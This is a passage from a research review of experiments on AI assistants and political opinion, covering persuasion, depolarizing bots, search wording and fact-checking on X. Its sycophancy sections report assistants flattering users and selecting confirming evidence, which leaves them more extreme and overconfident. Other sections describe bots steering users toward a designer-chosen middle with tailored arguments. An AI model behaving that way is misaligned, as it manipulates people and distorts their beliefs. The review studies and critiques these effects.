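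The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. Everyone in the trial had the conversation, so there is no way to tell how much agreement would have fallen without it. The researchers picked people who held a misconception, so some of the fall is probably the chance drift described earlier. If drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, and for the same amount in the warned group, the warning would have cut persuasion from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%. Still, most of the persuasive effect remained, even when the screen showed a photograph of the other party's leader.

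The transcripts suggest how the warnings worked. People who saw the stronger one wrote more and argued more, which DiGiuseppe and Robison read as motivated reasoning. Some of this arguing may be reasonable, since anyone should question a source more closely after learning that it favours one side. The warnings also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which could matter more than the effect of any single conversation.

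This seems to conflict with Fisher and colleagues' finding that noticing a slant did not protect people from its influence. However, Fisher and colleagues asked people about bias after they had formed an opinion, while DiGiuseppe and Robison warned them beforehand and tied the bias to a party they disliked.

Assistants are now becoming partisan symbols outside experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison point to Trump's executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government and a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organizers. Even in the group that saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warnings worked about equally well on both parties, so whether they divide the parties depends on who hears them. If only one party heard them, a conversation that would have moved both by 1.20 points would instead open a gap of 0.34 points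 between them. Hostility may also become more intense than a short on-screen notice. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite an experiment by Kim on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, in which an uncivil, partisan setting cut the effect of factual information from 6 percentage points to 3.

The model and its instructions were the same in every group, so persuasion fell because of what people had read about the model. An even-handed assistant could also be accused of slant, so removing slant from the model (covered in a later section) would not fully solve this problem.

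### Do the results hold outside paid surveys?

Researchers pay people to take part in these trials, and people might not read several hundred words about the minimum wage unpaid. Participants in Lin and colleagues' trials also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautions that the effects might not carry over to real politics. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether people will sustain demanding political conversations with AI outside a survey, and that the conditions that make models most persuasive may be the hardest to achieve.

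Payment may not fully explain why people keep talking to an assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could have stopped after two turns for the same money, but they stayed for seven on average. But in Hopkins and colleagues' first experiment, 15% of the people assigned to chat about tailored facts dropped out, compared with 7% of those whose chat only told them they were wrong. Even paid participants may leave when the facts are unwelcome, and in ordinary life people lose no money by leaving.

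Participants might also have changed their answers to please the researchers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues argue against this because an assistant that promoted a conspiracy theory raised people's belief in it but hardly changed whether they would post in its favour, and a wish to please should have affected both. This argument is only partly convincing, because agreeing with a theory in private is an easier way to please someone than posting it under one's own name.

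Asking people again later gives better evidence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points. The corrections of conspiracy beliefs faded less, perhaps because people had learned something specific about their own evidence.

Real-world exposure is growing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for text conversations with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. These reports show that AI has opportunities to persuade people, but they don't show that the conversations change anyone's views. A voter can ignore a campaign's text message, and someone who asks a chatbot about gun laws usually hasn't asked for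 an argument against their own side.

Linegar and colleagues' trial came closest to real conditions because it ran during the last days of a presidential race. Their AI-written material also increased trust in the election, but only until the result came in. The researchers suggest that people's confidence then depended mostly on whether their candidate had won.

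## What happens when an assistant is built to bring opponents closer

The persuasion trials showed that a model can bring two camps closer by arguing against both, but they were not designed to reconcile people. Other researchers have built assistants to do that. Some argue for a compromise or simply disagree with the user, while others pose as a member of one party, ask questions, or help two people talk to each other. Most had some immediate effect on people's positions or their feelings about opponents, though not always on both. Only one trial found a clear effect on positions a month later.

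### Arguing for the middle

Walter's Ukraine bot, which ran on GPT-4o, had each person's opinion on American aid to Ukraine. It openly argued for keeping aid at its current level, using one set of fact-checked arguments for people who wanted less aid and another for people who wanted more. After conversations of up to six minutes, 33% of the 393 people who talked to it had moved toward the middle, compared with 9% of the 418 who talked to the bot that validated their opinions. Most people in both groups gave the same answer as before.

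The average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 points relative to the control group. Walter reports this as about 20 percentage points, which seems to mean a fifth of the starting distance. The gap between liberals and conservatives fell from 1.86 to 1.58 points. A month later, the effect on distance from the middle was still statistically significant. People said they understood their opponents better, but they didn't like them any more than before and were no more likely to think their opponents shared their moral values.

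Walter's second trial (838 people, August 2025) was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants. Some participants chatted with the bot, some chatted with a person from the other side who earned a dollar for changing their opinion, and others read a text listing the arguments that the bot and the human persuaders could use. All three groups moved toward the middle by roughly a tenth, with no significant differences between them. The text had the largest effect, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

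The second trial had no control group that went without persuasion, so some of the movement may be the chance drift described earlier. People enjoyed the bot more than the text or the human, but it was no more effective. Participants moved further if they felt they had learned something, and less if they heard more arguments from the bot. Either the extra arguments put people off, or the bot argued longer with people who resisted. At the end, participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, and all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average.

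### Disagreeing bluntly or politely

Walter's bot had a destination in mind. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, tested bots that only disagreed, and varied how they did it. In early 2025, 1,035 Americans took part in two experiments. They rated their views on aid to Ukraine, the budget deficit, guns and energy, then wrote a few sentences about the issue on which their view was most extreme. GPT-4o-mini argued against that view in one of three styles:

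- The blunt bot avoided any language that acknowledged the other person's point.
- The receptive bot hedged its claims and acknowledged the person's view while disagreeing.
- The listening bot did the same and also asked questions about what the person thought.

Hruschka and Appel compared both bots with a control group that talked with a bot about firefighters. The blunt bot reduced the extremity of people's positions by 0.28 standard deviations and the listening bot by 0.27 (Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium). Each reduction is roughly a third of a point on a scale of extremity from 0 to 5.

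The bot's style affected how people felt about their opponents. On the feeling thermometer, people who had talked to the listening bot warmed toward those who disagreed with them by 0.23 more than the control group and 0.55 more than people who had talked to the blunt bot. Blunt disagreement therefore left people colder toward their opponents than the control group's chat about firefighters did, even though it softened their positions.

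The result for positions depends on combining the two experiments, because the four groups in the first experiment alone did not differ significantly (p = 0.236). The receptive bot, tested only in that experiment, also did no better than the firefighter chat on feelings. People who had talked to the listening bot were more willing to discuss the issue with a human opponent than those who had talked to the blunt bot. But when asked to reply to another participant's opinion on a new topic, they were no more receptive than anyone else. Hruschka and Appel measured these outcomes immediately after the chat, so it is unknown how long any effects last.

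### Breaking the link between party and position

Americans expect members of the other party to disagree with them, so one more disagreement teaches them little about their opponents. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, reasoned that an opponent who agrees or an ally who disagrees should have more effect. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans write down their position on an issue of their choice. GPT-4.1 then played a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might have talked with a simulated Republican who also opposed them.

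Kim and colleagues compared each group with people who had talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. They measured affective polarization as warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other, and this difference averaged 47.5 points out of 100 at the start. They also asked where people thought the two parties stood on the issue, and the perceived gap averaged 49.5 points.

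| Who the bot claimed to be | Affective polarization | Perceived gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent who agreed | −5.3 | −9.6 |
| Ally who disagreed | −3.1 | −4.6 |

People who met an opponent who agreed with them felt warmer toward the other party. People who met an ally who disagreed with them mostly felt colder toward their own party, which is a questionable way to reduce polarization. Opponents who disagreed also seemed to reduce affective polarization, but that effect disappeared when only people who had correctly identified the bot's position were counted.

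No version of the bot changed how extreme people's own positions were. In a follow-up with 1,627 people at least four weeks later, all but one of the other effects had disappeared. People who had met a disagreeing ally still thought their party's views were further from their own.

The trial had no group that talked about something other than politics, so part of the measured difference may come from the agreeing ally making people more partisan rather than the other bots making them less so. People were also less satisfied with their conversations with each of the other bots than with the agreeing ally, and less willing to have another one like them. This is a problem for any company that needs customers to keep using such an assistant.

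### Making the user do the arguing

Teachers have long asked students to argue against their own opinions, and classroom studies suggest that this makes them more open-minded. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with GPT-5.1 in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They had 469 Americans argue with the model, either for or against their own view of an issue such as postal voting. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone. The researchers also varied whether the exchange was a debate or a cooperative discussion, and whether participants could earn a bonus.

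Compared with people who played devil's advocate, those who defended their own view moved further toward the other side's position (d = 0.20) and lost more of their preference for people who shared their view (d = 0.21). This is probably because the model always took the opposite side from the user, so devil's advocates heard an eloquent defence of what they already believed instead of the case against it. About 17% of the devil's advocates never managed to argue against their own view.

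Defending one's own view against the model moved positions further than writing an essay did (d = 0.43), but its advantage in improving feelings about opponents was not quite significant (p = 0.058). Both comparisons are imprecise because only 58 people wrote essays. A cooperative tone helped only the devil's advocates, and the bonus did not improve anyone's feelings about opponents.

Two weeks later, 350 people came back for a second session on a new issue. People who had argued their own side again felt as differently about the two camps as they had at the start. The questions now concerned opponents on the new issue, though, so this isn't a clean test of whether the effects lasted. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at taking other people's perspectives between sessions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that arguments people invent themselves may take longer to affect them, but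 they hadn't planned this analysis, and the comparison included only ten essay writers.

A Socratic assistant asks open-ended questions about a person's argument and offers no opinions of its own. Braley (2025) registered a plan for an experiment with such an assistant in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*. The working paper *Beyond argumentation* reports what appear to be the results, from two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, on whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns, Socratic questioning moderated extreme positions more than writing a reflective paragraph, talking to a bot about one's emotions, or having a bot correct one's grammar.

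The second experiment compared Socratic questioning with grammar correction on abortion, handgun rules and voter identification. People with extreme positions became more moderate, gave more money across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The effect was largest on abortion, where the parties had agreed most beforehand. It was concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinion, tended to follow political leaders, and had little contact with the other party.

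This does not fit well with the fear that AI helps people rationalize, since the questions prompted people to give reasons for their own side. They considered more alternatives, though their arguments did not get better. A month later, only some of the effects had lasted, and there was little sign of change on issues people hadn't discussed. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that Washington, D.C. city proceedings have already used the platform, which conducts this kind of dialogue.

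| Trial | Positions | Feelings about opponents | Weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, Ukraine | Closer to the middle | Little change | Positions still closer |
| Walter, immigration | Closer, but no untreated group | Slightly better on one measure | Not measured |
| Hruschka and Appel | Less extreme | Warmer if the bot listened | Not measured |
| Kim and colleagues | No change | Better | Nearly all gone |
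| Zhu and colleagues | Closer to the other side | Better | Feelings back to the start |
| *Beyond argumentation* | Less extreme | More money given across parties | Mixed |

Persuading people to moderate their positions evidently doesn't guarantee that they will think better of their opponents. In the persuasion study described earlier, Argyle (2025) likewise found that messages that moderated some people's attitudes had weaker and inconsistent effects on their respect for the other side. Outside experiments, online political comments became more slanted but less hostile and toxic after ChatGPT's launch, according to *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. But this finding is about what people wrote, and a politely edited comment may hide an unchanged opinion of its target.

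### Helping people talk to each other

An assistant can also stay in the background while two people talk. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an October 2022 experiment that recruited 1,574 supporters and opponents of gun regulation and paired them for online chats. In randomly chosen pairs, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested three rewordings of their message every other turn, before it was sent. Some restated the other person's point, some acknowledged that the other view was legitimate, and some were just more polite. The user could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

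People accepted two thirds of the assistant's 2,742 suggestions. Nautilus reports that ratings of the conversation rose by about four points out of 100. The benefits went mainly to the partner without the assistant, who felt better understood and became more willing to respect opponents' views. Neither partner's position on guns changed. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and did not want the tool to change people's positions, because they thought AI should improve political conversation without pushing an agenda. Only 44% of participants were in chats that lasted the planned length.

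Later systems work on groups. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that follows a group chat and adds arguments nobody has made. In two preregistered experiments, the bot widened the range of arguments, and telling people that it was an AI made no significant difference.

The best-known group system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes down an opinion. The system drafts statements that it predicts the whole group will endorse, members criticize the leading draft, and the system revises it. In trials with thousands of British participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and opinions within groups moved closer together. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* examines what is still needed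 before public bodies could use it, including a way to judge whether the mediation is fair to everyone. *Beyond Moderation* describes a related method in which people vote on AI-written consensus statements during the discussion.

### What ordinary conversations lack

Most people who discuss politics with an assistant use one that wasn't designed to bring opponents closer. In the trial by Hewitt and colleagues, conversations with such assistants left the partisan gap unchanged, while deliberative polls on the same proposals had narrowed it. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and questions experts who disagree with one another. The assistants were told only to act as discussion partners, and the average conversation lasted ten minutes.

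Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the ordinary conversations, and the six models had much the same effect. If these shifts did not close the gap between the two parties, the parties must have moved by similar amounts on average.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may be more sycophantic than human opponents, but they did not test this. Zhu and colleagues' results fit the suggestion, since people moved further when the model opposed their view than when it defended it. But Kim and colleagues' disagreeing bots did not moderate anyone's position, so disagreement alone may not be enough.

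Another possibility is that people in a deliberative poll all get the same balanced material, whereas people in a chat decide what to ask. Walter's static text, which gave everyone the same arguments and moved people at least as far as the conversations did, supports this explanation. Polls also take much longer than ten minutes and bring people face to face with members of the other party, who may turn out to be more reasonable than expected. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, whose earlier work at Stanford produced the deliberative poll, asks whether automated deliberation could spread such a process to many more voters.

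Nobody has randomly assigned people to a deliberative poll or a chatbot, so the contrast is only suggestive. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, with different participants. The result is also hard to compare with the trials of depolarizing bots, because most of them measured how far individuals moved from an extreme, not the gap between parties. Walter's Ukraine trial did measure the gap, which fell by 0.28 points on a scale six points long, or about 5% of its length, compared with about 3% in the polls. But Walter excluded everyone who started in the middle, and the bot was designed to move people toward a particular answer.

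A better test would use Hewitt and colleagues' 65 proposals and randomly assign people to one of three groups. The first would talk to the ordinary assistant, the second would talk to the same model instructed to raise the best objections to their view, and the third would read the briefing material from the polls before talking to the ordinary assistant. Comparing the changes in the partisan gap would show whether ordinary conversations lack disagreement, balanced material, or something that only other people can provide.

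### Is steering people to the midpoint manipulation?

An assistant that moves people to a position its designer has chosen is doing the same thing as a campaign bot, whatever the position. Walter's trial makes this objection harder to dismiss. To people who wanted less aid to Ukraine, the bot could argue that "we don't pay all that much", only about 0.35% of American GDP. To people who wanted more, it could argue that "we pay a lot", about $175 billion. Both figures had passed a fact-check, but a supporter and an opponent of aid who compared notes afterwards would have good reason to feel manipulated.

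Walter replies that taking part was voluntary, that people knew they would discuss politics with an AI, and that the risk was no greater than in any political conversation. The middle option was also the most popular answer before the study screened people out, which makes it a less arbitrary target but doesn't make it right.

Tailoring may not be necessary. In Walter's immigration trial, a text with arguments for both sides worked at least as well as the bot, and its readers could see the case made to the other side. A designer who wants people to moderate could therefore show everyone the same material. This would remove the most troubling part of the method, though the designer would still decide which views to move people toward.

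Hruschka and Appel consider depolarization the wrong goal where one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic views, or where a minority is fighting for equal rights, because a depolarizing bot might persuade people that the oppressors have a point. They therefore chose issues on which they thought both ends of the scale were legitimate, such as how to allocate the federal budget. This leaves whoever chooses the issues to judge which views are legitimate. A bot that argues against everyone's most extreme view will also argue against views that are correct, and their trials, like Walter's, measured how far people moved, not whether they ended up better informed.

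Other designs do not try to change opinions. Argyle and colleagues, for example, tried to make people feel understood. *Beyond argumentation* reports that people who answered Socratic questions felt as much in control as those in the comparison groups. That is reassuring, but people can feel in control while someone steers them, and the study still counted movement away from the extremes as its result.

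Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an assistant by how it influences people rather than by which views they end up with. They consider its influence more acceptable the more it resembles what happens when citizens deliberate with balanced information, so people who disagree about tax policy could still agree on the standard. However, experts have to choose the briefing material, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that no choice is free of bias. They also note that polls go out of date, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that an assistant might sometimes inform people better than a poll would. For these reasons, they advise against training models to match the polls.

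Avoiding influence doesn't solve the problem either. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, which explains the same project, points out that rewarding a model for leaving users' views unchanged could lead it to prevent people from changing their minds when they want to.

Not everyone accepts agreement as a goal. A critique of the Habermas Machine in Communications of the ACM argues that finding consensus by machine, without people talking to one another, should not be called deliberation, and that democracy also needs conflict and dissent. This criticism applies less to an assistant like Argyle and colleagues', which helps opponents keep disagreeing with each other, than to a bot that tries to end the conversation only when the user has agreed to choose option 4, as Walter's instructions required.

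## What happens when users ask for what they already believe

In nearly all the trials so far, a researcher wrote the assistant's instructions. Outside the trials, users choose which assistant to open, how to word the question and which parts of the answer to believe. The Democrat in the handgun example could steer toward a comfortable conclusion with each of these choices, without the assistant stating anything false.

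People do steer AI assistants toward what they already believe, often without meaning to, but it is less clear that this pushes the two sides apart. When two economists tested an ordinary, agreeable assistant on 30 kinds of decision, it brought people with opposite leanings closer together. More than four in five of the experts they surveyed had predicted that it would push them further apart.

### How people word the question

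Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies with 9,906 people on Google, ChatGPT, Microsoft's AI-powered Bing and tools built for the research. In one study, 768 people gave their opinions on six subjects, including nuclear energy, future crime rates and the health effects of caffeine, and wrote what they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated which way each search term leaned. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned one way or the other, and these tended to lean toward what the person already thought. The correlations were modest, from 0.13 to 0.24, but the link was stronger (0.34) when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about.

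Only 8% of the people in that food study said they had worded their search to confirm a belief, and leaving them out hardly changed the result. Someone who suspects that coffee is harmful types "caffeine health risks" because they are thinking about risks. Even a person who sincerely wants the right answer can therefore end up with one-sided evidence, without any motivated reasoning. Political searches followed a similar pattern. In the weeks after the 2020 presidential election, Google users searched more for a Trump win, relative to a Biden win, in states that had voted more Republican (r = 0.53).

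To see what the wording does, Leung and Urminsky assigned people at random to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups held similar beliefs beforehand on average, so any later difference came from the query. This table gives the difference in standard deviations (Cohen's d):

| Subject | Google results | ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|
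| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |

The ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) replies moved people by about half a standard deviation, even though the replies acknowledged the opposing view. In a check on the Google studies, 251 people saw identical results under different search terms, and their beliefs did not differ by search term, so it was the results that had changed people's minds.

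These experiments assign people opposite queries, which exaggerates what happens when they choose their own. In a more realistic study of 751 people, half searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words, and the rest used the balanced query "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those using their own words, a person who started one point higher on the belief scale ended 0.64 points higher. With the balanced query this fell to 0.55, so people still mostly kept their beliefs. The slant of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of the 0.64.

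Asking users to correct for their own wording helps only partly. A second search did not weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after. Asking people, before they searched, to imagine the results of the opposite search roughly halved the difference between those assigned to search for benefits and those assigned to search for risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about how age affects mental ability. A chatbot gave either the most relevant answer or one covering several perspectives, both about 250 words long. People who got the broader answer ended with more positive beliefs about ageing (3.98 versus 3.40) and found it just as useful and relevant. Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the tool works better than instructing the user.

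That is plausible, but the researchers did not test the two remedies against each other. The chatbot result is an average shift, so it doesn't show that people who disagreed at the start ended up closer together. The topics were also mild. The ageing study followed criticism of President Biden's age, but the researchers left out his name to avoid stirring party loyalty. They expect broader answers to have less effect where people resist changing their minds.

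In an early comparison, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) found that people asked more one-sided questions of a conversational search tool than of an ordinary search engine, and that the problem was worse when the tool expressed opinions that matched theirs. Current assistants differ a good deal from the tools they tested, so the findings may not hold for them.

### What an agreeable assistant does to political opinions

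A sycophantic assistant can return one-sided evidence even when the question is fair, because the user has revealed their opinion elsewhere in the conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how such assistants affect political views in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate their view, instructions to question it, or no instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

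*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a chatbot that validated people's views raised their extremity by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04, while one that questioned their views lowered extremity by 2.28 points and also reduced certainty. If all Democrats and Republicans started on their own party's side of the scale and moved outward by 2.68 points, the partisan gap would widen by about 5.4 points. But GPT-4o without instructions did not make people significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers.

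The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of giving users facts that support their side from the effect of telling them how sensible that side is. People who talked to an agreeing chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeing one, but only when the chatbots used facts. Validation affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

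A company could remove every compliment from its assistant without removing what polarizes users. If a user favours a ban, an assistant that drily lists four studies supporting it would probably harden that user's opinion more than one that says "great question" and cites nothing.

Users are poorly placed to notice bias in a chatbot that agrees with them. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, and consistently chose to talk to the agreeing ones. A company that relied on users to report political bias would therefore get complaints about chatbots that disagree with users, even when the agreeing ones are just as biased.

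People also prefer agreeable assistants outside politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant. Those who got the agreeing version were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the assistant more and rated its answers higher.

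### Why even an ideal reasoner can be misled

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that these results need not depend on human weaknesses such as vanity or party loyalty. In its model, a perfectly Bayesian user tells an assistant their current hypothesis and asks for more evidence. A sycophantic assistant draws examples that would be typical if the hypothesis were true, rather than drawing them from the world as an unbiased assistant would, and the user takes them for an ordinary sample.

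To take an example with invented numbers, suppose 70% of studies would report a fall in crime if gun bans cut crime, and 30% would report one if they don't, because of chance and poor methods. A study that reports a fall then multiplies the odds that bans work by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and one that reports no fall multiplies them by 3/7. Suppose also that bans don't work, but the Democrat starts out 60% sure that they do and the Republican 40% sure.

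If the assistant draws ten studies from the whole literature, about three will report a fall. The Democrat's odds go from 1.5 to 1.5 × (3/7)⁴ = 0.05, a probability of about 5%. If the assistant instead picks the mix that the Democrat's hypothesis predicts, seven of the ten will report a fall, and the odds become 1.5 × (7/3)⁴ = 44, a probability of 98%.

| Where the ten studies come from | Democrat | Republican | Gap |
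|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading any | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The whole literature | 5% | 2% | 3 points |
| Each user's own hypothesis | 98% | 2% | 96 points |

All ten studies are real in every case, and neither voter updates incorrectly. The Republican reaches the correct answer, but only by luck, since the assistant would have shown the same mix of studies if bans had worked. Unlike Alice and Bob in the death penalty example, these two voters move apart because they read different studies.

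Batista and Griffiths also prove that a whole population learns nothing this way. Take 100 people who are all 60% sure that bans work, and suppose 60 of them tell the assistant that bans work and 40 say they don't. Each gets one study chosen to suit what they said. The chance that the study reports a fall is 0.7 for the first group and 0.3 for the second, or 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 overall. A fall raises a person's belief to 78%, and no fall lowers it to 39%, so the average is 0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 39%, which is 60% again. After ten studies each, the average is still 60%, but typically around 60 people are close to certain that bans work and around 40 are close to certain that they don't.

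The result depends on the user not knowing how the assistant picks its evidence. A Democrat who knew would learn nothing from the ten studies and stay at 60%. The model also assumes that people voice each hypothesis in proportion to how much they believe it, which simplifies the math but is probably not how people talk. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a feedback loop in another model of an ideal Bayesian. The assistant affirms a hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant affirms that too.

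### The number game

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Here the rule was that all three numbers are even. Most people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, GPT-5.1 showed each player a new sequence, and the player stated a guess and how sure they were of it. Every sequence the researchers specified obeyed the true rule, and only the way of choosing it differed:

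| How the assistant chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 produced results statistically indistinguishable from those of the version designed to confirm people's guesses. Players who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and those who still failed came to doubt their incorrect guesses. A fifth group used GPT-5.1 with instructions to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but no instructions about choosing numbers, and 11.8% of that group found the rule.

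The comparison between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 is solid, but the others are weaker. Sequences that contradicted people's guesses did not lead to significantly more discoveries than sequences that fitted them. Players in the random group were more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), so their drop in confidence is less certain than it looks. Nobody played without an assistant, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary GPT-5.1 is worse than thinking alone.

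GPT-5.1's replies may have a cause other than flattery. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a model might treat a stated guess as a request to verify it, or might continue the pattern in the conversation. The reason would make little difference to a voter who types "I think the ban worked, what does the research say?" But the voter could also get counterarguments, while the players got only numbers.

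### Which parts of the answer people keep

Users may retain only one side of an issue even when the assistant presents both. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three studies of political conversations with ChatGPT, on topics such as immigration. The studies tested for selective exposure (seeking out information that fits one's views) and selective avoidance (shunning information that doesn't).

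Roughly a thousand participants showed little tendency to ask questions that sought support for their views, and no tendency to avoid opposing information. The bias appeared after ChatGPT answered. In a second study, 970 people read replies that agreed with them, disagreed with them or were balanced. They found the disagreeing replies least credible, and those replies made them look for more information on their own side. In a third, 495 people chose arguments to read from a set of previews and picked more of the ones they agreed with.

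A broader answer may not always make up for a narrow question. Leung and Urminsky found that people shown both sides of a health question generally took in both. On immigration, a balanced answer also lets people choose among the arguments. People who scored higher on intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong, were more open to arguments from either side.

### Which assistant partisans choose

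People can also pick an assistant whose politics they like. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two chatbots for checking news headlines. The researchers named sample sources for each chatbot, The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but did not label either liberal or conservative. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three quarters of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

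The choice of chatbot mattered less than those figures suggest. In another study, 412 people used both chatbots, and a correct verdict changed their trust in a headline by nearly the same amount whichever chatbot gave it. Trust in true headlines rose by about one point on a five-point scale, and trust in false ones fell by about 0.8. But when a true headline went against a person's politics, a chatbot they saw as politically distant raised their trust somewhat less.

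Both chatbots were right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline. They were this accurate partly because both had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. On true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust by about a point, an effect about as large as that of a right verdict. Choosing a partisan assistant would therefore do the most damage where the assistants disagree about the facts.

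Outside the laboratory, users sometimes do ask for what they already believe. On X, users can reply to a post and ask an AI assistant, Grok or Perplexity, to check it. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1.67 million such requests from February to September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. When both assistants judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one called it true and the other false. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from these assistants changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But people's reactions depended on their party when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, and not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

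### Checking the other side's posts

Even if an assistant is fair, a partisan can use it unfairly by asking only about opponents. *Request a Note* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people on Community Notes, the X system in which volunteers write corrections, prefer to challenge posts by the other party. By contrast, Renault and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans were both more likely to ask assistants about posts by Republicans. Democrats' requests fit the pattern of challenging the other party, but Republicans' requests may only reflect their feeds, which probably contain more posts by Republicans.

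Users who ask an AI to check a claim they doubt are often told it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. Someone who asks "is this true?" to embarrass an opponent therefore has about an even chance of publicly confirming the opponent's claim.

It is harder to tell which users want confirmation of what they already believe. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify requests to Grok, and it labelled 24.4% of them rhetorical or not really questions. They found the requests by searching for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this", so their sample leaves out people who told Grok what to conclude. People who asked doubtful questions were also not necessarily hoping for a no. Some were probably checking good news about their own side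 before sharing it.

Assistants reach posts that volunteers miss. Only 3.3% of the queried posts in Wack and Warren's final sample carried a visible Community Note. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 69,157 posts on which users had called on Grok, and users had also requested a note on 11.2% of them.

### Do users want to be challenged?

The strongest evidence against the echo chamber comes from an experiment by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest, how much to give a stranger, what the stock market will do and whether to support a policy. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to an AI model, which in one version was instructed to be more sycophantic than usual.

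The ordinary model favoured the user's side, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet the final choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than when such people decided alone. The chance drift toward the middle described earlier can't explain this, because the people who decided alone had also stated a leaning. Ten of the 30 tasks showed at least weak signs of convergence, and one showed at least weak signs of divergence. The extra-sycophantic version reduced the convergence but did not leave people further apart than those who decided alone.

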